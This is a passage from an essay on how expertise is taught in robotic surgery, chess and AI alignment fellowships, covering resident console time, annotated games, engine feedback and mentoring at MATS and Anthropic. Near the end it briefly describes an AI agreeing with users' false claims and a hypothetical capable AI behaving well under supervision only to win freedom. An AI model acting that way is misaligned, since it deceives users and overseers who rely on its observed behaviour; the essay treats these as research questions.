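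Apprenticeship was therefore only one reason radical mastectomy persisted, and some surgeons, such as Fisher and Crile, did come to doubt the operation. But apprenticeship can pass on an error faithfully, because residents learned the technique and the theory together, and operating tested only the technique. A laser builder who doubted a teacher's advice could ignore it and see whether the laser worked, but a surgeon who doubted radical mastectomy had to try a smaller operation on a patient whose life might depend on the choice, and one patient's outcome would have proved nothing. Finding the error required a trial that randomly assigned 1,665 women to different treatments and followed them for many years.

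### Why a robot can leave the trainee with little to do

In open surgery, the attending usually needs an assistant. A resident holds tissue aside and suctions blood, and often opens the patient before the attending arrives and closes after the attending leaves. Residents also have plenty to do in operations through small cuts, where someone has to hold the camera.

US regulators approved the da Vinci, the most common surgical robot, in 2000. Its four arms hold a camera and instruments inside the patient. The attending surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet away and can control all four arms alone, including the camera. The resident may stand at the bedside, changing instruments and clearing fluid, or watch from a second console. The attending can hand over the controls, but that slows the operation and keeps the patient under anaesthesia for longer.

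Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, compared open and robotic surgery in *Shadow Learning* (2018). Over two years, he watched 94 operations at five hospitals, for a total of 478 hours. He then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals, without knowing beforehand which trainees their surgeons rated highly and which they rated average. Residents learned open surgery by gradually taking on more of it, as they always had, but very few became competent with the robot this way.

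In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane describes a resident called Kristen, who is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes during a four-hour robotic prostate surgery. If she makes a mistake, the attending taps a touch screen to take back control in front of the whole team. In open surgery, a resident who loses the lead still has something to do, but a resident quoted by Medical Xpress (2018) compared losing the robot to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap."

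In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. His observations began in 2013 and centred on urology, so the figure doesn't describe every programme today. But *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training* (Green, Mahuron and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of general surgery with a similar pattern. In that study, 63% of residents had taken part in a robotic operation, but only 18% had used the console.

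Green and her colleagues interviewed 24 surgeons who taught with the robot. These surgeons had learned to use it after finishing their training, when they already knew how to operate. Their residents have to learn surgery and the robot at once, so the surgeons' own experience is a poor guide to teaching them.

Attendings were still as skilled and as willing to see residents succeed, but they no longer needed a resident's help, and much of the teaching had happened because of that need. When a tool lets an expert work alone, novices can lose the work they learned from. Junior researchers face the same danger when AI agents take over their tasks.

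### How a minority learned anyway

Beane found that the residents who succeeded relied on three practices, which he calls "shadow learning" because they went against the norms of surgical training and happened largely out of sight. He gives examples in *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* (2022).

Some residents specialised early, often while still in medical school. They looked for research projects and mentors that would get them near a robot, and neglected other subjects. This may leave them badly prepared for an emergency. If a surgeon accidentally cuts a vein, the team may have to pull the robot away, open the patient and repair the damage by hand, which requires the general training these residents cut short.

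Residents also rehearsed away from patients. One watched a one-hour video of an operation about 200 times. Simulator software often ran only on the surgical robot's own console, so residents had to wait into the evening for an empty operating room. Public videos tended to show operations in which nothing went wrong, and some senior surgeons complained that simulators included too few errors to recover from.

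The third practice was to struggle through operations with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked for star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Others rotated to hospitals with little robotic experience, where they looked like experts by comparison. Residents told Beane that they were tense and nervous, but that this was how they learned. Graduated responsibility is meant to give residents the same struggle with an attending close enough to intervene. With less supervision, patients bore more of the risk.

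Beane's interviews can't show how much each practice helped. Residents ambitious enough to spend their evenings on a simulator might have learned faster anyway, and he relied on senior surgeons to tell him who was good. It is also unclear whether patients have suffered. He cites a review of 50 randomised trials in which robotic surgery had outcomes comparable to those of other methods. He suggests that experienced surgeons' good results may hide worse ones from poorly trained beginners, which is possible, but an average over all surgeons can't confirm it.

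### Second consoles and recorded time

Some hospitals have bought a second console, so that an attending can pass control to a resident and take it back immediately. Rahul, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, found 12 studies of such systems. One of them, by Leon and colleagues, covered 126 hysterectomies. Trainees who had already finished residency operated for a median of 54 minutes with two consoles and 39 minutes with one. Complications occurred in 10.2% of operations with two consoles and 5.2% with one, a difference that may be real but could easily be chance in so small a study. In the only randomised trial, 40 medical students tied knots on a simulator, and the second console did not make them significantly faster.

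The robot records who is controlling it. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) used these records to measure how much trainees operated in 59 lung operations at one hospital. Every operation had two consoles, and every trainee had passed a simulator course and assisted at ten operations. Junior residents still accounted for only 2% of the time in which anyone was using the instruments, and senior trainees for 23%. Senior trainees accounted for more than half of that time in 6 of their 42 cases.

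Residents in other programmes have done more of the operating. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) covers 66 records from a community hospital programme in Ohio that also had two consoles. Residents typically did between 51% and 75% of the operation. Most of them were in their last two years of training, and the most common operation was a hernia repair, where a mistake is less dangerous than one near the artery to the lung. Residents also chose whether to submit a record. *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kieslich, Jardine and colleagues, 2026) covers 420 operations, in which junior residents had 26.8% of the console time on average and senior residents 42.4%.

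A second console makes it easier to hand over part of an operation, but the attending still has to decide to do it. Attendings can see from records how seldom they do. Guo and his colleagues say their hospital's training culture has shifted since they reviewed the data, but their evidence is anecdotal. Console time is also a rough measure of learning, because slower residents accumulate more of it.

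Another remedy is to give the bedside work to someone else. *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (2026) describes a transplant and liver surgery programme in which trained assistants went from attending 17.2% of robotic operations to 95.1%. Among operations with a trainee present, the share in which the trainee acted as the main surgeon rose from 18.9% to 94.2%. That increase is much larger than any reported for second consoles, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in a single programme. The trainees were also fellows rather than residents, and nobody recorded how much of each operation they did.

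### Simulators and surgical judgment

Practice on models does make residents faster. In *Robotic enterorrhaphy model for junior residents* (2026), the average time to repair a piece of bowel with the robot fell from 18.5 minutes in the first session to 13.2 in the third. Eight of the 38 residents had dropped out by then, which may have exaggerated the improvement, but an analysis that accounted for differences between residents also found one.

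It is less certain that such gains carry over to patients. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (2025) reviews one study in which simulator scores predicted how well surgeons rejoined the bladder and urethra in a real operation, and another in which scores had no significant relation to performance in operations on pigs. Many trainees also can't get this practice. Of 735 Italian trainees and young surgeons surveyed for *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties* (2026), 41.8% had no usable simulation software and 54.4% worked in a hospital without a second console.

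Most robotic surgery courses teach hand skills. Coriaty, Raiche and Lusty know of none that concentrates on decisions (*Bridging the knowledge gap in urology residency*, 2026). After each of 42 robotic prostate operations, they asked the surgeon and the resident who had assisted at the bedside what had been difficult. Residents tended to mention visible problems, such as bleeding or a poor view, while surgeons named the cause, such as a narrow pelvis or tissue that had stuck together, and explained how they had dealt with it. Beginners probably miss such causes in open surgery too, and the study had no open operations for comparison. But residents who spend robotic operations at the bedside have few chances to act on a cause and see whether they were right.

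Coriaty and her colleagues suggest that surgeons go through recorded operations with residents, pausing to explain what they noticed and why they changed course. Beane and Juho Kim have worked on a similar project, a free library of surgical videos that surgeons and residents can annotate. In 2022 they were testing an early version at a few teaching hospitals.

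## Chess: annotated games, coaches and engines

Beane and Kim's library of annotated operations has a much older counterpart in chess. Players write down every move of a serious game, so anyone with a board can replay it a century later. An annotated game adds comments on the moves, the alternatives and the players' reasons. A learner can simply read it through, but she can also use it to test her own judgment:

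1. She replays the game up to an interesting point and covers the next move.
2. She chooses the move she would play.
3. She writes down her reasons, including the reply she expects.
4. She uncovers the master's move and the comment, and compares both with what she wrote.

The third step is the easiest to skip. After seeing the master's move, she may believe she nearly chose it herself, and only her notes can show that she didn't.

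### A queen move in one of Botvinnik's games

Exeter Chess Club's page on Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet player who became world champion in 1948, includes a game suited to this exercise. The learner stops before White's 27th move. White's bishop is in the middle of the board, while Black's has just returned to its starting square. The annotator points out that White's bishop is not a bad bishop, and that Black's is the one with no scope. Beginners learn that a bishop is bad when its own pawns stand on squares of its colour and block its path. Two of White's pawns do stand on such squares, but the bishop is already in front of them.

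Black also has a weak pawn on White's left side of the board. No other black pawn can protect it, and White has no pawn in the same column, so a white rook could attack it from the far end.

Suppose the learner decides to bring her rook to that column. She writes that the pawn is weak and that Black will have to use a piece to defend it. Then she uncovers the move and finds that White moved his queen to the left edge of the board, where it attacked nothing. According to the comment, the queen was heading for a square beside the weak pawn, deep in Black's position, and had to go at once because Black could keep it out by moving his bishop one square. Black moved the bishop, but the queen still got through. White then brought his rook to the column the learner had chosen, advanced a pawn to break up Black's defence, and won a pawn six moves after the queen move.

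The learner's notes show that she picked the right target, and even a rook move that White made two turns later, but didn't consider what Black would do in the meantime. She can look for that mistake in the next position. If she had compared only the moves, she would have marked hers wrong and learned little.

Unlike the learner, the annotator knows who won, which makes it easy to describe a win as the execution of a plan, whether or not the player had one at the time. Players who annotate their own games can at least remember some of what they were thinking.

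### Publishing the analysis

In *One Hundred Selected Games*, Botvinnik annotated the games he considered his best from before he became world champion. They begin with the Soviet championship of 1927, when he was 16, and end with a tournament at Groningen in 1946. A reader can learn much more from them about how Botvinnik won than about how he went wrong.

*The Botvinnik Method For Chess Improvement*, a post on the chess site Lichess, reports that Botvinnik refused to count notes made within a few hours of a game as annotations. To guard against careless analysis, he published his work so that other people could criticise it. In a foreword published by New in Chess, Andrew Soltis writes that Botvinnik was the first to emphasise what a player does before the game. Botvinnik set out his method in a tournament book in 1939, and his personal habit spread nationally and then internationally.

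Cal Newport's *Mikhail Botvinnik and the Invention of Modern Chess Training* notes that Botvinnik taught three later world champions, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik. As with Halsted's successful residents, the selection of talented pupils may explain much of their success.

Publication is a good check on chess analysis because a critic needs no special standing. If Botvinnik wrote that a line of play wins, and an unknown reader found a reply that saves the game, anyone could set up the position and see who was right. But readers could correct only the mistakes they were strong enough to find. Once chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and find moves, became far stronger than any human, players used them to check famous annotations. They found that some recommended moves lost and some criticised moves were good. Learners who had tested themselves against those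 books must sometimes have marked their own correct answers wrong.

### What a coach adds

An annotated game gives every reader the same comments, whereas a coach can respond to a learner's reasons. If a learner shows her coach her notes on twenty positions, he may notice that she usually finds the right target but forgets the opponent's reply. He can then choose positions where the only difficulty is anticipating the reply. She might have noticed the pattern herself, but people are not good at seeing what they habitually leave out.

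The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness suggested in 1994 that analysing games alone was probably less effective than individual study guided by a skilled teacher. Players can get some of the same help without hiring a teacher, because opponents often go through a tournament game together afterwards, and the weaker player hears what the stronger one was considering.

### How masters see a position

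In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered better moves than less accomplished experts but did not look much further ahead. De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds, and the strongest could put nearly all the pieces back from memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a similar memory test to a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds, the master correctly replaced about 16 of some 25 pieces, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost almost all of this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which also bring suitable moves to mind. They had tested only three people, but other researchers confirmed the main result. *The cognitive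 difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports that even beginners process real positions differently from random ones.

Players build up this store of patterns slowly. Simon and Chase estimated that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours playing or studying chess. A learner who wants to reach master level sooner would like to know whether to practice alone, with other players or with a coach.

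### The evidence on practice and coaching

Chess is convenient for this research because its players have Elo ratings. Masters are usually rated above 2,200 and grandmasters above 2,500.

In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (2005), Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues asked about 400 tournament players how they had spent their time on chess. Serious solitary study was the strongest predictor of rating. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of it in their first decade of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. All the activities together accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings.

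In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) gave more weight to practice with other people. They surveyed 104 players in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. A tenfold increase in hours of group practice was associated with a rating 243 points higher. Among players with the same amount of group practice, those who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 79 to 257).

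The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Gobet and Campitelli counted tournament games as group practice, while Charness and colleagues treated tournaments separately. In the Buenos Aires data, rating correlated more strongly with group practice than with individual practice, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The result for coaching is also hard to interpret. That analysis treated a player who had a few lessons as a child the same as one who had worked with a grandmaster for ten years. The 168-point gap is large, but some of it may exist because promising players and coaches seek each other out.

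Players also differed greatly in how much practice they needed. Gobet and Campitelli could trace the progress of 34 Buenos Aires players to master level. These players had practised for 11,053 hours on average when they reached it, but the fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608. Some other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Campitelli, who also played and coached chess, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* that many people reached much higher levels than he did with much less practice, and that some of his pupils came to be among the best players in Argentina.

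Psychologists still disagree about how much practice can explain a player's rating. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) puts the figure for the Buenos Aires players at 18%. Ericsson's reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), cites a figure of over 50% from an analysis of many fields. That analysis used a stricter definition of practice and corrected for measurement error. The dispute is mostly about which activities should count as practice, and neither figure measures what a coach contributes.

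Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, including Charness, tested Ericsson and Charness's suggestion about teachers more directly in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019). If lessons make study more effective, an extra hour of study should go with a bigger rise in rating for players who have had many lessons than for those who have had few. They looked for this difference among 377 players from the 2005 study and did not find it. Allowing the effect of study to vary with lessons and books explained only another 0.2% of the variation in peak rating, no more than expected by chance.

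Players who had taken private lessons for longer had higher ratings, even after allowing for their study, tournaments, books and starting age. The link was clear only among players under 44, and group lessons were not clearly associated with ratings. Private lessons may have helped in some way that did not depend on how much a player studied, or ambitious players may have taken more of them. The survey counted years of instruction but did not measure how good the teachers were. Burgoyne and colleagues think the effect of world-class coaches remains an open question.

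They also found that the number of chess books a player owned was as closely related to peak rating as hours of study were. This fits the idea that players learn from annotated games, but strong players have more reason to buy books, and owning a book doesn't show that a player studied it by covering up the moves.

### Recalled hours and self-selection

These surveys depended on memory. Gobet and Campitelli asked players to report their weekly practice hours for every year of their chess careers, which for some spanned decades. A grandmaster who cannot remember how much he studied at 14 may assume it was a lot, or may guess too low if he believes he succeeded through talent. Burgoyne and colleagues say that nobody knows whether such errors make practice look more or less important than it is.

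Surveys of current players also miss those who gave up. If people with little aptitude tend to stop early, the players with the most hours will tend to be those who had more talent to begin with. A study of young Dutch players in a national training programme found that time spent studying chess was as strongly related to skill among those who dropped out as among those who stayed. But all of them had been good enough to enter the programme, so the study couldn't show what happens to ordinary beginners.

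*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) avoids relying on players' memories by using time-stamped records of what 44,213 players did on Chess.com and how their ratings changed. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice, or work designed to improve performance, were 3.61 times as efficient for learning, though some worked better than others. This is the best evidence so far that how people practise matters as well as how long, but the players chose their own training. Someone who studies on a particular evening may be more determined to improve than someone who plays another quick game. The study also compared kinds of practice, so it does not settle whether players need a coach.

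On Lichess, players can have Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, analyze a finished game. It evaluates every move and shows the best alternative. Its rating was 3,641, far above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied about 52,000 people who played against computer opponents on the site. Those who asked for analysis improved more, but the apparent benefit disappeared when Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of the analysis from the players' motivation.

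To do this, they needed something that affected how often players used the feature but was otherwise unrelated to their improvement. They used the number of games other people analysed that day, and whether the player had already discovered the feature. The second choice is questionable, since keen players probably discover it sooner. A simple comparison of users and non-users can't show that engine analysis works, but it would be rash to conclude that the analysis teaches nothing.

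The records also show that players asked for analysis after about 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their defeats. A coach could help just by insisting that students start with the games they lost, even without adding anything to the engine's analysis.

### Computers as sparring partners

Chess computers gave ordinary players an opponent to practise against before they were strong enough to correct the best players. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka used the uneven spread of early chess computers to measure how much this practice helped. The computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead during those twelve years and lost their advantage afterwards.

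Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average, enough to make a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The gain is small, but they knew only whether players lived where the computers were on sale. Players who trained with one probably gained more.

Other differences between the two regions might have affected their players, but some details suggest that the computers were responsible for the gains. Players gained mainly if the best machine on the market was stronger than they were. They gained less in countries with plenty of chess events, where they could already find human opponents. Early computers were also more useful for practice when they played Black, because as White they always opened in the same way. Their owners therefore usually practised as White, and Western players did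 seem to improve more with White than with Black, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One drawback of the training was that players with access to computers were less likely than those without to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that machines play consistently, while people get tired and distracted, so players who practised against machines had fewer chances to learn how to exploit lapses.

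Kramnik grew up in Russia and had Botvinnik as a teacher. He later listed what young players had that he had lacked, including chess engines, which gave them strong opponents that were available at any hour and never got tired.

### Learning from a program that is better than everyone

Chess computers in the 1980s were weaker than the best players and could teach them little. In the board game Go, strong programs arrived much more abruptly. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and a year later anyone could download a program stronger than any professional. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019. It uses a Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move the program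 could find.

Before the release, the average move lowered a professional's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30%. The players made fewer serious errors, and their worst error in each game was smaller. Professionals may not use a program during a match, so they must have remembered what they learned from it. Players at every level improved, but younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

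Most of the improvement came early in the game. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty at that stage, when players have more to learn. But early positions also recur more often, so a professional can memorise the program's answers to them. Memorising good opening moves makes a player better at Go, but it may not make her better at judging a position that neither she nor the program has seen.

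A Go program can show that one move is better than another without giving the reason, so it teaches less completely than a good annotation. In the exercise with the covered move, the learner can check her choice with an engine. If her choice was wrong, she may work out why by trying out replies, but the engine can't use her notes to identify which part of her reasoning was sound.

Chess players can also all consult the same engine. Riedl and Bogert found that players who used its feedback converged on a narrower range of strategies. Surgical residents can compare the habits of several attendings, but players who all study with Stockfish lack an equally strong source of differing advice.

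### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach leading players chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but humans had not. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

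Most of these concepts would have been no use to a student. The researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not yet know but could learn from a few examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

The lessons took much the same form as the exercise with an annotated game. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were, and could not have described them fully.

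In one of the first positions, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference between the resulting positions is that, in AlphaZero's, a pawn that had been sheltering the black king has moved forward one square. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade because players count a queen as worth nine points and the other two pieces as six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is then better if the pawn has moved and lost if it hasn't.

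All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson. Three saw 12 positions before and 12 after, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they chose the program's move in a quarter of positions before the lesson and almost half after it.

Schut and colleagues reasonably call this a proof of concept. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The later positions may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers in this test tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas, but they had no comparison group that studied equally strange moves unrelated to the concepts.

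If the improvement was real, the grandmasters learned something that neither they nor their teacher, AlphaZero, had put into words. They already knew a great many patterns they could relate it to, and a beginner shown the same bishop move would probably have learned nothing. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable test in chess because the program has beaten strong opponents. Without such a record, agreement with a teacher would be poor evidence of judgment.

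### Chess and the six conditions

Chess has the clearest test of success of the three apprenticeships, because both players and everyone watching accept the result of a game. The result is less informative about any single move, since a player can blunder and still win if her opponent doesn't notice. Annotators used to give their opinions of individual moves, and engines now evaluate them much more accurately.

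Feedback is also fast. A tournament game ends within hours, and an engine can find the losing move seconds later. Players can repeat this cycle thousands of times, though many prefer not to review their losses.

A coach's rating measures playing strength independently of reputation, but chess has no comparable measure of teaching ability. Campitelli's best pupils surpassed him, so a learner who always chose the highest-rated coach could miss a good teacher.

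A chess player who makes a mistake loses some rating points at worst, and she can return to the same position afterwards and try another move. Her coach therefore doesn't need to intervene beforehand and can let her go wrong for as long as it is instructive, which an attending surgeon often can't do with a trainee.

The rules of chess don't change, so a pattern from a game Botvinnik played in the 1930s is still worth knowing. Opening fashions change quickly, especially since engines began to overturn old recommendations, but a learner can check one with an engine before relying on it.

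Working alongside an expert for a long time matters less in chess than in surgery. Grandmasters did much of their early study alone, which they could do because the written moves record everything that happened on the board. The record leaves out only what the players were thinking, which a learner has to get from their notes, a coach or the opponent after the game. An annotated record of a research project would also leave out some of what was done, as the laser builders' diagrams left out the length of an electrical lead.

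## How alignment researchers are trained, and what feedback they get

Many alignment researchers start with a fellowship, a few months of paid, full-time work on a research project under an experienced mentor. Large fellowships include those run by MATS (2026), a non-profit whose name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The figures on the size and results of both fellowships are self-reported.

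### Two fellowships

MATS counts 527 alumni since it began in late 2021, and now runs three cohorts a year. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. The next cohort will last twelve weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Some fellows work on policy, biosecurity or other subjects, so the totals include people who are not training in alignment research.

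Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, or ten hours out of 400 over ten 40-hour weeks. Many get more. At the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One mentor in the summer cohort used the weekly hour to go through the fellow's research log and also encouraged daily written updates. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project stalls.

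Fellows rarely have to devise a research question unaided. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run within MATS, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones. Some other mentors assign a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. Fellows write a research plan around the middle of the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end.

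Fellows can then apply to continue for six to twelve months. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) says the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and presentation. About 75% of fellows continued according to the January 2026 guide, and over 80% according to an announcement in May. The extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme, so the first ten or twelve weeks are often just the beginning of a project.

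The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people over six months. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. In a January 2026 job posting, Anthropic named 15 of the possible mentors and mentioned a possible extension. Here too, mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month to spend on computing and aims to produce something public, usually a paper.

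### What graduates do next

MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% went on to join the company full time. In its January posting, it said that over 80% had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. These figures may be consistent, since a fellow can write a paper without publishing it or decline an offer.

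*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis, examined more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can both count the same person as a success. The analysis leaves out anyone who didn't list a fellowship on LinkedIn, and its author relied partly on subjective judgment to decide who worked in AI safety.

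None of these figures shows how much the fellowships taught. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, and people selected from so many applicants might have done well anyway. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). Only 123 alumni replied, and those who did well were probably more likely to reply.

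### Nanda's account of research taste

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. By the summer of 2026 he had worked with about 60 fellows at MATS. He thinks research taste includes choosing questions and experiments, as well as working out which claim from messy results is worth sharing.

Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent matters. He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which gives poor answers at first and needs many varied examples to improve. A researcher who chooses a project and waits to see how it turns out may get one example in several months, but a mentor can give an opinion in a minute. Nanda therefore advises trainees to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to find out why whenever they are wrong. He also suggests that they paraphrase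 the mentor's argument and ask what they have missed.

An interpretability researcher needs to know how language models work, what the standard techniques can show and which earlier findings to build on. With that knowledge she can explain why an idea feels wrong, or decide against her intuition. She also needs a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to keep going when experiments fail. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their ideas long before those ideas are good. He recommends writing down predictions and seeing a few favourite projects fail.

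Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a researcher finds out whether she used them well:

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging code, interpreting a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the main ideas of the field, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to drop a direction, spotting a bad idea without first doing a project on it |
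| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Some of the quick skills have slow parts. A programmer notices a bug at once if it crashes the program, but a program that feeds the model text in slightly the wrong format may still run and give results that are only a little worse. Nanda also lists among the slow skills recognising when a result only seems to support a claim.

Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first. He says they can take a question from a mentor or extend a published paper, and practise on projects that take one to five days. Applicants to his early 2026 intake also began with a short project, spending about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. About 32 of them then took a five-week course that ended with a two-week project in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects went on to twelve weeks of research, with a weekly 90-minute meeting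 for each pair. Nanda says his main role is to provide research taste while trainees develop their own.

Nanda bases this account on long experience of supervising, but he doesn't compare trainees who predict their mentor's answers with trainees who don't. The exercise teaches a trainee to agree with her mentor, which improves her judgment only where the mentor is right. Nanda acknowledges that experienced researchers make mistakes. He wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* for people in interpretability, but hopes it is also useful to "any empirical science with short feedback loops", and possibly more widely.

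### What other mentors look for

Abram Demski works in agent foundations, a field with much less feedback. It applies mathematics and philosophy to questions such as when people can justifiably trust an AI system. On the MATS page for his stream, he says a fellow's suitability is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill." A philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

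Demski thinks the sense of what is worth proving depends on philosophical depth, whereas Nanda would stress having seen many projects succeed or fail. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Demski is describing the applicants he wants rather than how they got that way. But an agent foundations researcher would find it hard to follow Nanda's advice to collect examples, because few questions in that field have been settled clearly enough to use as examples.

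Arthur Conmy, a former trainee of Nanda's who also works on interpretability, cares most about whether a fellow can run experiments quickly. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but finds it easier to steer a project himself than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. This is a sensible way to get results in ten or twelve weeks, but a project's success may reflect Conmy's judgment more than the fellow's.

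### A trainee who runs an experiment

A fellow might want to know why a language model agrees with users who say false things. Her mentor suggests looking for a pattern in the model's internal activity that causes the agreement. She collects a few hundred conversations in which a user says something false, and separates those where the model agreed from those where it corrected the user. She averages the model's internal activity over each group, then subtracts the correction average from the agreement average to get what researchers call a steering vector. If she has found the right pattern, subtracting this vector from the model's activity while it writes an answer should make it agree less.

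By the afternoon the researcher knows whether the code runs and whether the model still writes sensible English. By evening she has also found that the model agrees with fewer false statements than before.

The vector might just be making the model contrary, so the next day she tries it in conversations where users say true things. If the model starts correcting them too, her hypothesis is wrong. She also subtracts random vectors of the same size, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect. These controls take two or three days, and the results are consistent with her hypothesis. Unless her code has a subtle bug, she has learned something definite about this model and these conversations.

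Her mentor then has to decide whether she should test the method on three other models or search for the training data that produced the pattern. He chooses the tests, and two weeks later she knows that the method works on two of the models. She doesn't know what the search would have found, so she can't tell whether he chose well.

Conference reviewers respond months later, probably after the researcher's main fellowship has ended. They can judge whether the paper is clear, new and competently done. But its importance for safety depends on other things, such as whether more dangerous systems will mislead people through a similar mechanism, and whether better training data would have solved the problem more easily. The researcher may never find out whether the question mattered.

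Work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts, is an example from Nanda's own field. Many researchers published small improvements to the technique, and experiments could show whether each new version did better on some measure. By September 2025 Nanda, who had worked on some of these papers, had decided that most such improvements were no longer worth pursuing, because the technique had not changed the field as much as he had hoped. He still thinks it is a useful tool, and he acknowledges that calling the work a fad is controversial. The researchers waited much longer for this judgment than for their experimental results, and it was still one expert's opinion.

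### A trainee who writes an argument

Another fellow, who has no experiment to run, wants to argue that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence about how a very capable AI system would behave unsupervised. If the system expects people to give it more freedom for behaving well, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so a patient but untrustworthy system would look the same as a trustworthy one.

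His early weeks might resemble those in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, an account of a nine-week fellowship elsewhere. The fellow spent the first three weeks listing smaller questions and drafting outlines, and used weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager to narrow the subject. At this stage the imaginary trainee learns mainly whether his mentor finds the question clear and interesting.

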